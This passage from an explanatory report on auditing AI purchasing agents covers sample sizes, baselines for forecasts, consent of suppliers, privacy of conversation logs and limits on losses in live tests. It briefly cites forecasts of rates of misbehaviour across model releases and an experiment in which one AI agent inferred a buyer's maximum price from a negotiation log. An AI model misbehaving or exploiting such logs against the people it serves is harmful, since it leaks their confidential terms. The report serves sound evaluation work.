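independent choices. With ρ = 0.5, this is 400/10.5, or about 38. Even endless repetitions of the same 20 scenarios would be worth only 40. Running 40 scenarios ten times each also takes 400 runs but is worth about 73. Cherep and colleagues built 1,500 trials from 50 pairs of products and used standard errors that allow for this kind of grouping, and Anthropic allowed for several deals by the same person.

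The audit should also predict better than a simple rule that needs no audit, such as that a purchasing agent always chooses the lowest expected cost. Suppose that in 80 of 100 orders one offer is both cheaper and more reliable, so any sensible rule predicts them correctly. If the expected-cost rule correctly predicts 10 of the other 20 orders and the audit correctly predicts 14, their overall scores are 90% and 94%. Both scores are high mainly because of the 80 easy orders. The two methods can be compared only on the other 20, which are too few to show that the audit is better.

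How accurate a forecast looks can depend on the baseline. Usman's prediction error of 0.17 was 62% lower than the error from assuming that the posts had no effect, and 55% lower than the error from a harder baseline, which used the average effect on each decision across the four development-stage models. The short test therefore measured something about the particular model, not just which decisions are easy to influence.

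Williams and colleagues' forecasts did less well against a simple baseline. Across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a correlation across categories can be high simply because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay forecasts. The replay forecasts had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

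The engineers should write down the audit's predictions, the baseline and the measure of error before they examine the orders. Otherwise, they could try several versions of the audit and report the one that happened to fit. If they use some orders to estimate the choice model, they should test the model on different orders.

### Consent, confidentiality and limits on losses

Field tests affect suppliers who may not know they are taking part. Asking a supplier to quote for an order that the manufacturer does not intend to place wastes the supplier's time, so invented offers should be tested in a copy of the ordering system. For live tests, the manufacturer could ask suppliers in advance to agree that some orders during the year will be part of a study, without saying which. Knowing about the study may change how suppliers behave, but telling them avoids deceiving them.

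In Project Deal, Anthropic used the weaker model only in markets whose deals were not carried out, so nobody lost real money because of it. A live comparison of two purchasing models could cost people using the weaker one real money. Reusens and colleagues argue that people who delegate purchases should give informed consent and understand how far they remain responsible for an agent's choices. There is no worldwide agreement on who is to blame when an agent makes a poor choice.

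Conversation logs can also be sensitive. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) had one AI agent buy headphones from another, then asked a third to estimate the buyer's maximum price from the conversation. In one version, the experimenters first removed prices and phrases about the budget. A supplier who obtained the manufacturer's logs could try to estimate the manufacturer's maximum price in the same way. Removing names and figures may therefore not be enough, and the manufacturer should restrict who can read the full conversations.

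Protecting privacy can also make the results less representative. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information from the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They also excluded business accounts and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so their estimates describe only part of the model's use. A manufacturer that leaves out confidential contracts may likewise exclude its largest orders, where caution matters most.

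The manufacturer should decide before a live test how much it can afford to lose. If it sends 40 orders to Supplier B, it should expect ten delays, costing 600 in total. If delays are independent, the chance of 16 or more is about one in 40, and that many would cost at least 960. But a port strike could delay every shipment at once, so the software should also limit how many orders are outstanding at once. It can exclude parts the factory can't run without, require a person to approve large orders, and end the test when losses reach a fixed amount.

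The measurements can also go out of date when the model changes. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that an update could drastically change which products a model bought, even though the products had not changed. Usman recommends repeating an audit after any change to the model, prompt or scaffold. The manufacturer can keep a set of purchasing scenarios and run them on each new version before that version places any orders. If the old version chose Supplier A in 77% of 200 different scenarios and the new one chooses it in 60%, the difference is almost four times its standard error, and the engineers should estimate the choice model again. If another company can update the model without notice, the engineers should run a smaller sample of the scenarios every week.
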